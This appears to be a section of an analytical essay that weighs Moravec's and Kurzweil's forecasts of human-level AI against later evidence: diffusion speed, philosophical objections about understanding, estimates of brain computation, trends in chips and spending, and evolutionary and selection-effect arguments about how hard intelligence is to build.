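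Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, grant even more to the optimists. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A common reply to the prediction that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases is that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and his colleagues accept this reply, but ask whether simulations and better regulation could make trials faster. If they could, past delays would be a poor guide to future ones.

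This view counts against forecasts that go straight from what AI can do to what it will change, such as predictions that AI will automate most of the economy, or make a century of progress, within a few years of matching people. It also counts against Moravec's timetable. Even if his fourth-generation robots arrived on time, they would have only ten or twenty years to spread before the date he gives for them to replace people in every essential task. Machines should also be slow to acquire physical skills that they must learn by trial and error among people.

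This argument doesn't rule out forecasts of faster computers, AI that can do longer tasks, or human-level AI in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan expects AI to do any task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify, because handing it over would expose them to unknown dangers. He is forecasting what people will choose, and they may choose otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the world of advanced AI that they describe.

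Their 2025 essay also predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the best possible performance. This claim about ability could be wrong without weakening the argument about delay.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The historical comparison is also weaker for new organisations, because much of the delay comes from existing ones having to change how they work. *Superhumanism*, Platt's magazine profile of Moravec, describes companies in which machines take over the assembly line, then bookkeeping and product design, and finally management. A company that started out this way would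 not have to retrain anyone, though it would still have to deal with customers, courts and regulators.

The leading AI companies have adopted AI quickly, already leaving most of their coding to it, and they are the ones that build the next models. In his machine-learning conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that his framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues found that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Still, self-improving AI is a large exception to Narayanan's framework, because machines that improve their successors are central to Moravec's forecast.

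### Whether a program can understand

Some of Moravec's critics go further than these arguments and believe that computers can't think. The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* in *The New York Review of Books* and, as Platt notes, twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas. Penrose holds that human understanding is not computation, and he argued for this at length in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

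Gödel showed that for any fixed system of rules for proving statements about numbers, if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, we can construct a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved it, the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it cannot prove the statement, and the statement is therefore true. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see a truth that the system can't prove. Penrose concludes that no set of rules, and so no computer program, can capture what mathematicians do.

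Most logicians reject Penrose's argument, which would provide the exception in Moravec's test, an ability that brains have and computers lack. A typical objection is that the argument depends on knowing that the system proves only truths. Nobody could know that about a program that reproduced a human mathematician, mistakes included, and when people can establish that a system is reliable, a computer can follow the same proof.

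AI's success with open problems in mathematics suggests that computers can do much important mathematics even if they lack some kind of mathematical insight. It does not refute Penrose, because a proof can follow accepted rules from start to finish.

The philosopher John Searle made a different objection in 1999, when he reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Two years earlier, IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Searle imagined a man who can't play chess, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, describe positions on a chessboard. He looks them up and passes back the symbols listed in the book. If the book is good enough, he wins without knowing that he is playing a game. Searle thought that Deep Blue understood no more than the man does, and that a faster computer would only shuffle meaningless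 symbols more quickly.

The usual reply comes from functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes someone flinch, complain and be more careful next time. A functionalist would look for an understanding of chess in the whole system of man, book and symbols, since the man acts only as its processor. Searle answered this kind of reply by saying that the man could memorise the book and still understand nothing. Functionalists can say that the system he has memorised may understand things that he doesn't, but by this point both sides are mostly restating their intuitions.

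Moravec had made a better argument in high school. According to Platt, he suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. If every part passes on the same signals as the neuron it replaced, the person will keep talking and working, and will insist that nothing has changed. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle considered a similar case and allowed that consciousness might fade while behaviour stayed the same. But if consciousness can vanish without affecting what a person does, a machine could do the same things without being conscious.

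People still use the objection to dismiss forecasts about AI's abilities. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the writers Tyler Austin Harper, who holds that language models will never understand anything, and Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a word-guessing program. It criticizes many on the left for treating such claims as if they settled what AI will be able to do.

"Understanding" has two meanings here, which is part of the trouble. Brooks also said that Deep Blue had no idea it was playing a game, but he meant that a small change to the rules would defeat the program and not a person, which anyone could test. That lack of understanding limits what a machine can do, and engineers can measure it and try to fix it. Searle's objection is about whether any meaning or experience lies behind the performance, and passing every test of adaptability would not by itself answer it.

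The objection matters much more for the part of Moravec's vision about who will be there to enjoy the future. If Searle is right, the robot surgeon's patient dies during the operation, even if the program then talks as though the patient had survived. The universe that Moravec hoped to see filled with thought would be filled with calculations that mean nothing to anyone.

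## Does computing power set the pace?

Moravec's dates depend more on how fast machines calculate than on whether they can understand anything. He estimated how many instructions per second a computer would need to do a brain's work, then extended the trend in computer prices to find when a cheap machine would reach that speed. His forecast assumes that the estimate is sound, that the trend will last, and that the programs will arrive soon after the hardware. His critics attacked the last assumption hardest.

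### The brain as 100,000 retinas

Nobody knows how to program most of what a brain does, so Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, whose job robot builders could already imitate. This sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye has about 100 million neurons, which detect edges and movement. About a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain, each for one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs did much the same thing with video.

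The calculation has three steps:

1. Each image requires a million detections. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each one, or 100 million instructions per image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

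This method starts from what the retina achieves, so it does not require a theory of how neurons work. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Paul Hughes objected that tiny protein tubes inside each neuron might also be computing. Moravec replied that if they were, their contribution would already show up in the retina's output. This answers the objection for the retina, but it does not show that the rest of the brain does as much computation per cubic millimetre.

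The third step is the weakest. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain has 30,000 times the volume of one square centimetre of tissue that thick, so his ratio of 100,000 implies a retina of about a third of a square centimetre. An adult's retina covers about eleven square centimetres. With that area and Moravec's thickness, the ratio drops to about 2,700, and the estimate for the whole brain drops to less than 3 million MIPS.

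Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, pointed out in the same commentary that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more in the same space. He preferred to compare numbers of neurons. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small.

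As printed, that correction would lower Moravec's figure instead of raising it. At 1,000 MIPS each, 1,000 to 10,000 retinas come to 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which would make his figure ten to a hundred times too large. Sandberg's other estimate does raise the figure. He counted about 10⁸ cortical columns, groups of around 100 neurons that may work as units, with each column linked to 1% of the others. That gives 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one computer instruction, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

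Moravec defended the use of volume. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so he expected natural selection to get the most computation out of a given volume, however many cells it contained. He admitted that the retina might be more or less efficient than the rest of the brain, so his estimate could be too high or too low. The estimate also assumes a program that imitates neurons in groups of a few hundred. In an article for the website Edge, Moravec wrote that finer detail would require more computing, "maybe a lot" more.

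Markus Meister, who studies the retina at the California Institute of Technology, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019) that the retina is not particularly simple compared with other neural circuits. He was sympathetic to scaling up from it to get an upper limit on the brain's computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and gave the retina less weight than estimates based on the brain's own mechanisms, which mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on real numbers per second). He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software.

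An operation in this sense differs slightly from one of Moravec's instructions, but that hardly matters at this level of precision. His figure falls within Carlsmith's range, even though he seems to have got the size of the retina badly wrong.

### What Deep Blue confirmed

Moravec also checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two figures agree.

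Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, though. If a brain were equivalent to 10¹³ instructions per second, the same match would imply an efficiency of about a third, and if it were equivalent to 10¹⁶, about one three-thousandth. Either would sound reasonable for an organ that evolved to find food and deal with other people, so the check is consistent with Moravec's estimate but also with estimates a hundred times higher. It also assumes that equally good play takes equal amounts of computation, although Kasparov could have examined only a tiny fraction of the positions that Deep Blue did.

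### Why the dates moved

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave a candid account of how his forecasts had changed:

| When | Instructions per second to match a brain | Basis | Machine he had in mind | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | No new estimate | – | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | Late 1990s |
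| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold while his predicted date slipped by more than forty years, but the larger estimate explains little of the delay. His view of who would pay for the machine changed more, and the price he had in mind fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of several million. Computing power per dollar has to double more than twenty times to make up for the lower price, but fewer than seven times to make up for a hundredfold error about the brain.

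A hundredfold error delays the forecast by only about 6.6 doublings of computing power. That is 6.6 years if computing power doubles every 12 months, 10 years if it doubles every 18 months, and a little over 13 if it doubles every 24. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, did a similar calculation for the best supercomputers. They would match a brain between 2004 and 2008 if it needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, and between about 2015 and 2024 if it needs 10¹⁷, a thousand times as many.

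This means that not knowing much about the brain affects hardware forecasts surprisingly little, but only because computing power grows so fast. If it took five years to double, the same hundredfold error would shift the forecast by 33 years.

### Speed or knowledge

All this gives a date only for the hardware. Moravec expected programs to follow because of the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, because researchers bought cheaper machines as computers improved. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) describes how they went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 prices had little further to fall, so researchers' machines became faster instead, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Within a few years programs were reading print, recognising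 speech and steering cars across the country. A theorem-proving program that ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer solved an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years.

Chess offers a rough comparison, because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines throughout the stall. Chess programs kept improving until one beat the world champion. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

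The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had chosen convenient examples. He said many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech, handwriting and image analysis because they thought those fields needed faster computers. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much knowledge a program had, and Hanson questioned whether faster computers would help there.

Moravec replied that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would speed up the gathering of those terabytes. Moravec fell back on the weaker claim that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances", and that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly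 got vastly more of it.

Language models have since settled part of this argument. A neural network gains knowledge when it is trained on a huge amount of text, which takes a lot of computing power, so faster computers did help with problems that had seemed to be about knowledge. But the text had to exist first, and people have written far more about medicine than about how a wet plate feels as it starts to slip. A robot can't learn that feeling from text. Moravec was closer to right about language, but Hanson's objection still applies to manual work.

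Hanson also pointed out the awkward implication that, if the speed of researchers' computers sets the pace, a funder should fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec tried this in a small model where a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each and need 100 million, which takes twenty years if power doubles every year. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and spends the savings on hardware, each starts with about 100 times the power, and their computers reach the required level in year 14.

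He then rejected the plan because ten people could not do enough trial and error. He wrote that discoveries depend on luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This concedes that the number of people working on a problem also sets the pace. Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

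Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, pointed to the Fifth Generation project, a large AI programme that was promoted for its machines' logical inferences per second but achieved little. He said that intelligence requires both speed and the right structure. Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is about a thousandth the size of a person's, whereas AI programs had run with a hundred million times less computing power than a human brain. This explains well why early AI disappointed people, but it doesn't show that enough computing power produces intelligence. Elephants have larger brains than ours, which suggests that power alone is not enough.

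### A brain's worth of arithmetic for $1,000

Moravec expected 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030, and by one measure he was right. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in 2025, performs roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks use. Personal computers in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so performance improved nearly a millionfold in 28 years, doubling about every seventeen months.

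However, this comparison makes the forecast look better than it should. A graphics card is this fast only when it can do the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, whereas Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer. For that reason, he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. The card also has only 16 billion bytes of memory, about 6,000 times less than the 100 trillion Moravec estimated for the brain, based on one byte for each connection between neurons.

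Such a card can run a small language model that writes usable code and answers questions on most subjects, which no computer could do in 1998. It can't run the strongest models of 2026, and a robot connected to it can't cook competently. By Moravec's 1999 test, that shortfall might count against his view, but the missing memory and a lack of suitable training are more likely explanations than an ability that only brains have.

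Training is the larger omission because, as Carlsmith points out, a computer that can run an AI system may be far too slow to train it. Training one image-recognition network took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ it used to classify a picture. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run known when it made the estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The $999 card would need about 160,000 years to do that much computation.

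Moravec did foresee that manufacturers would train robots on large computers and copy the results into smaller ones. But he imagined factory machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, and a thousand of these cards would still need 160 years. He also underestimated how much people would spend. He asked why anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of real ones were available, and concluded that AI must wait until a computer as powerful as a brain cost $1,000. But the copying he described in the same paper can justify the expense, because a company needs to train a model only once and can then rent out copies to millions of customers.

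Matching the brain's computing power does not guarantee matching its abilities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so together they match 150 million human brains by Moravec's measure. These chips do much valuable work, but not everything that 150 million people could do. Computing power limits what researchers can attempt, so it helps determine the earliest date at which machines could gain an ability. The actual date also depends on methods, data and money.

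### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Any forecast of this kind also depends on computers continuing to improve. Moravec was reassured that earlier predictions of a halt had been wrong. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometres, experienced engineers published reasons why progress was about to end. It sped up instead, partly because research laboratories had developed solutions years earlier. The same worries returned in 1996, at 0.1 micrometres. Bostrom was more cautious, and in 1998 he thought that Moore's Law could predict little beyond the next fifteen years, though chips might keep improving after that.

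In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage provides better tools for the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Growth in any single technology follows an S-curve, flattening as the technology reaches its limits, but another then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He counted five such technologies, starting with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. Across 49 machines, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001.

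Kurzweil's model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. If W is that knowledge, then dW/dt = kW, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, at a rate g. The equation becomes dW/dt = k·exp(gt)·W, with the solution W = W₀·exp[(k/g)(exp(gt) − 1)]. The growth rate itself now grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. The formula printed in his essay grows more slowly, with t² in the exponent, but the curve he fitted to the historical data is a true double exponential.

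We can now check that curve's prediction. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. For 2026 his curve gives about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, 1,000 times what the $999 card does in 16-bit arithmetic. The card is up to ten times faster with less precise 4-bit numbers, but even then it falls short by a factor of 100. Computing power per dollar kept growing, but its doubling time got longer, while Kurzweil had expected it to get shorter.

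Kurzweil based his law on the history of life and technology as well as on computers. In his account, the first steps in the history of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Early tools such as the wheel took tens of thousands of years, new technologies around the year 1000 took a century or two, and those of his own day took a few years. He treated all this as one accelerating process and expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

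The feedback in his model is real enough for chips, since computers help to design computers. But nothing comparable connects the evolution of body plans in the Cambrian with the speed of a chip factory. Without such a connection, the history of life adds only a hand-picked list of events with shorter and shorter gaps between them.

### Modis's milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicts a "Singularity", change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, writes that a central graph in the book uses milestones he collected, and he acknowledges their faults. He had combined fifteen timelines, containing 302 events, into 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One arrived without dates,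 so Modis added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

Modis even wondered whether the acceleration was an illusion, since people remember recent events better than distant ones. Someone had told him, for example, that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones beside the Internet. A historian making such a list in 1900 would probably have included the telegraph and the railway, and concluded that history was speeding up towards 1900. If this explains the acceleration, it undermines every curve drawn through such milestones, including Modis's own.

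He assumed that all milestones are equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap therefore means a larger change. Fitting an exponential curve to the data put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change soon after 2022. Assuming an S-shaped process instead, in which change peaks and then declines, put them in 2033 and 2078.

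In a later update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis observed that none of the milestones due by 2018 had appeared. This is a fair point against the exponential curve, but he has also revised his alternative. Modis (2022) expected the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) has a new list of fourteen, beginning with fire. It counts AI as a milestone of 2023, ten years ahead of the old forecast, and places the next around 2050. Modis concludes that the acceleration may be at its peak. Yet the last five gaps between milestones on his list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the decline he expects appears only in the fitted curve.

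His other argument, which doesn't depend on milestones, is based on natural growth, such as that of rabbits in a fenced field. The rate depends on both how much growth has happened and how much room is left, so growth follows an S-curve that at first looks exponential. By the time the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% too high, and most people could tell the two curves apart. Modis reasoned that a trend with serious effects on society must already be at about a tenth of its ceiling, so the trends in Kurzweil's book had roughly tenfold growth left. He answered the objection that new technologies start new S-curves by saying that these fit inside a larger S-curve.

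Modis is surely right that there is a ceiling somewhere, but you can't tell where from the early part of a curve. He predicted that the number of transistors in Intel's processors would grow at most eightfold after 2012, to roughly 25 billion. Nvidia's H100, a different kind of chip, had 80 billion by 2022. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a while at 33%, but by 2024 about two thirds of the world's people were online.

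### Who pays for the growth

Chip sales are a better guide to the next few years than either man's curve. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Signs of further slowing aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

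In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* had reported that total computing capacity was doubling every seven months. The nine-month figure covers only new capacity, so the difference between the two doesn't show that growth slowed during the year. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Running AI agents depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, as well as on raw arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity measured with these factors included grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A forecast based only on operations per second would have missed much of the improvement.

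All these rates are faster than the yearly doubling that Moravec saw in the 1990s, but he and Kurzweil tracked computing power per dollar. These rates are for total computing power, which also grows when companies buy more chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the total computing power of the AI processors that Broadcom shipped doubled. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was only about 20% more powerful.

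Growth in computing power that depends on spending can reach financial limits before physical ones. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, spending must rise by 77% a year, or about seventeenfold in five years, to keep total computing power growing 2.5 times a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can borrow, and AI may earn enough to pay for more. But the computing power used in training runs for the leading language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, faster than chip sales, and training runs cannot grow faster than the total supply of chips indefinitely.

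If quarterly sales of computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year, they would be almost a hundred times larger after five more years. The same increase would take about thirteen years if spending stayed flat and growth came only from cheaper computing.

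## Does human evolution show that engineers can build intelligence?

More computing power helps only if somebody can find a program worth running on it. Moravec expected people to find one. He reasoned that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. One problem with this evolutionary argument is that people would be here to make it even if their own evolution had been a freak accident.

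### From flight to thought

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) treated clever animals as proof that thinking is possible, just as birds had shown that flight was. He wrote that they should give people great confidence of matching nature "in short order". In his 1978 revision, he changed this timescale to about as long as other technological achievements had taken. He also added the premise that if something is too difficult for our technology to build, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature.

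Taken literally, that premise was false in 1978, when no laboratory could build a bacterium from raw chemicals. Moravec presumably meant that technology would eventually make it true, which is easier to believe but doesn't tell us when.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, responded to the first version with a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even on computers a billion times as powerful. He also objected to using animals as a guide to design, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Nearly all animals use nerve cells, but that doesn't show that nerve cells are the best way to think. This objection helps the evolutionary argument, because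 it means engineers can choose among designs that natural selection could never reach.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

By AI he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, judged by its behaviour, so Searle's objection about understanding doesn't apply. "Before long" meant within centuries. He concluded that AI would arrive in that time unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stopped people from building it.

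Chalmers saw that a critic could accept the first premise but reject the second, because evolution might have needed enormous luck or a history too complicated to repeat. He therefore added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who suspects extraordinary luck will now reject the first. Chalmers still found the first premise plausible. However, it is no longer a plain fact of biology, because the fossil record shows that evolution produced us but not how much luck that took.

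### The premise that carries the weight

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, gave luck a premise of its own. Their "argument from problem difficulty" goes like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
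4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Nobody in this debate disputes that evolution produced human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also grant that engineers will probably solve any problem that isn't extremely difficult. This assumption is fairly generous, since it requires that somebody will pay for the work and nobody will stop it.

Inferring that engineers can build intelligence because evolution produced it requires support from outside biology. In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how difficult a problem is. Planning and theory let people master fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, but people can run far fewer trials than evolution did, so the size of their advantage probably varies from problem to problem.

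As Shulman and Bostrom point out, someone with enough faith in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that had defeated natural selection. Someone with no faith in engineers won't be swayed by how easily evolution produced intelligence. The argument is useful to people in between, who think engineers can probably match evolution's blind search as long as it didn't depend on extraordinary luck.

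The argument from human evolution depends almost entirely on the premise that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. Normally we could infer this from the fact that evolution produced it. If a stranger opens a lock in a minute by fiddling with it, the lock is probably easy to open. But if we heard only about the strangers who succeeded, and never how many had tried, one success would be much weaker evidence.

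### Planets with nobody to ask

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Suppose that intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life. The intelligent beings on those planets will find that evolution produced them. Now suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. If the universe is large enough for this to happen anywhere, the intelligent beings there will find the same thing.

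Sonar is different, because people could have evolved even if bats and dolphins, which both have it, had not. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, most civilisations would live on planets without it, and we would probably be one of them. Finding it on Earth is therefore good evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. Shulman warns that an engineer can't trust the answer this reasoning gives about intelligence.

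If intelligence is easy to evolve, there are probably many workable designs that can be reached through a series of small improvements. If it needed a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident, workable designs may be extremely rare, and engineers who keep making small improvements might never reach one.

### Two rules for reasoning about our own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people may infer from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, or from some relevant group of them. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also a reason to favour theories on which more observers exist.

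Suppose a thousand planets have life, and you consider two theories equally likely. Under the easy theory, intelligence evolves on 100 of the planets. Under the hard theory, it evolves on one. Each planet with intelligence has the same number of people, and the others have only simpler life.

With the self-sampling assumption, you ask how likely a random person is to live on a planet where intelligence evolved. The answer is 100% under either theory, so the odds stay even. With the self-indication assumption, you also take into account that the easy theory predicts 100 times as many people. The odds become 100 to 1, which makes the easy theory about 99% likely.

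In this example, the self-indication assumption gives the same 100 to 1 odds as the naive approach of ignoring selection effects and treating Earth as a random planet with life. Such a planet has a 10% chance of intelligence on the easy theory and a 0.1% chance on the hard one.

Shulman's slides describe a radio show that makes the assumption look natural. The host flips a coin and phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails far more likely. The objection is that the people in the directory already existed and could have noticed that nobody called, whereas no one exists before birth to find out whether they will be born.

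The assumption also leads to conclusions that are hard to accept and seem to override the evidence. Suppose the biological evidence made it a trillion trillion times more likely that intelligence evolved through a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident than that it evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a believer in self-indication should still risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting that it evolved easily. Worse, a believer who gives any chance to the existence of infinitely many people like us must end up certain of it.

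If intelligence evolves easily, we need to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. The self-indication assumption favours explanations that leave plenty of planets like ours, such as that travel between stars is practically impossible or that civilisations destroy themselves before they try it. So the assumption that most favours human-level AI also counts against a machine civilisation spreading into space, which is a problem for Moravec in particular. Shulman and Bostrom add that the same assumption can make it seem likely that we live in a computer simulation, in which case the lack of visible civilisations may not be reliable evidence of anything.

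People who reject self-indication need evidence that a selection effect couldn't have produced. The two main kinds are the timing of our evolution and the intelligence of animals that are not our ancestors.

### What the timing can rule out

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted a coincidence. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun should burn steadily for about 10 billion. Evolution and nuclear physics have no obvious connection, so the typical time for intelligence to evolve could have been thousands of times shorter than the life of the Sun, or thousands of times longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to live on a younger Earth. If it were much longer, intelligence would evolve on only a few planets, at a time comparable to the life of their sun, as it did on ours. Carter concluded that intelligence is improbable on any one planet.

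He attributed the improbability to hard steps, evolutionary transitions so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets where intelligence ever evolves, the share that have it by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, where T is the length of the habitable period.

According to Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Carter put people halfway through the habitable period and allowed only one or two hard steps. Later models suggest that the Earth will become uninhabitable much sooner, in one to two billion years. If 1.1 billion years remain out of 5.5 billion, we arrived four fifths of the way through, and the formula allows more steps:

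| Number of hard steps | Share of successes this early, if we arrived halfway through | Share this early, if we arrived four fifths of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 4 | 6% | 41% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1% |

On average, hard steps divide the habitable period into equal gaps, including the gap between the last step and the end of the period. A final gap of one fifth of the period therefore suggests about four hard steps. With twenty, we should expect to have arrived much closer to the end. Shulman puts the number between zero and seven.

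We can't tell from the timing how hard those steps were. Hanson gave the example of someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and whose attempt you hear about only if all five open. Some of the locks usually take less than a minute and others take days. In the attempts you hear about, every lock that usually takes much longer than an hour will have taken about a quarter of an hour, whether its usual time is ten hours or a million years.

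Still, a small number of hard steps helps the evolutionary argument, because it means our ancestors can't have evolved hundreds of separate improvements in brain design unusually fast by luck. Natural selection made the improvements between the hard steps at its ordinary speed.

It also matters which steps were hard. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Engineers can skip the first four because they already have computers and electricity. McCarthy similarly commented in 1976 that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years at the lower levels, perhaps among bacteria.

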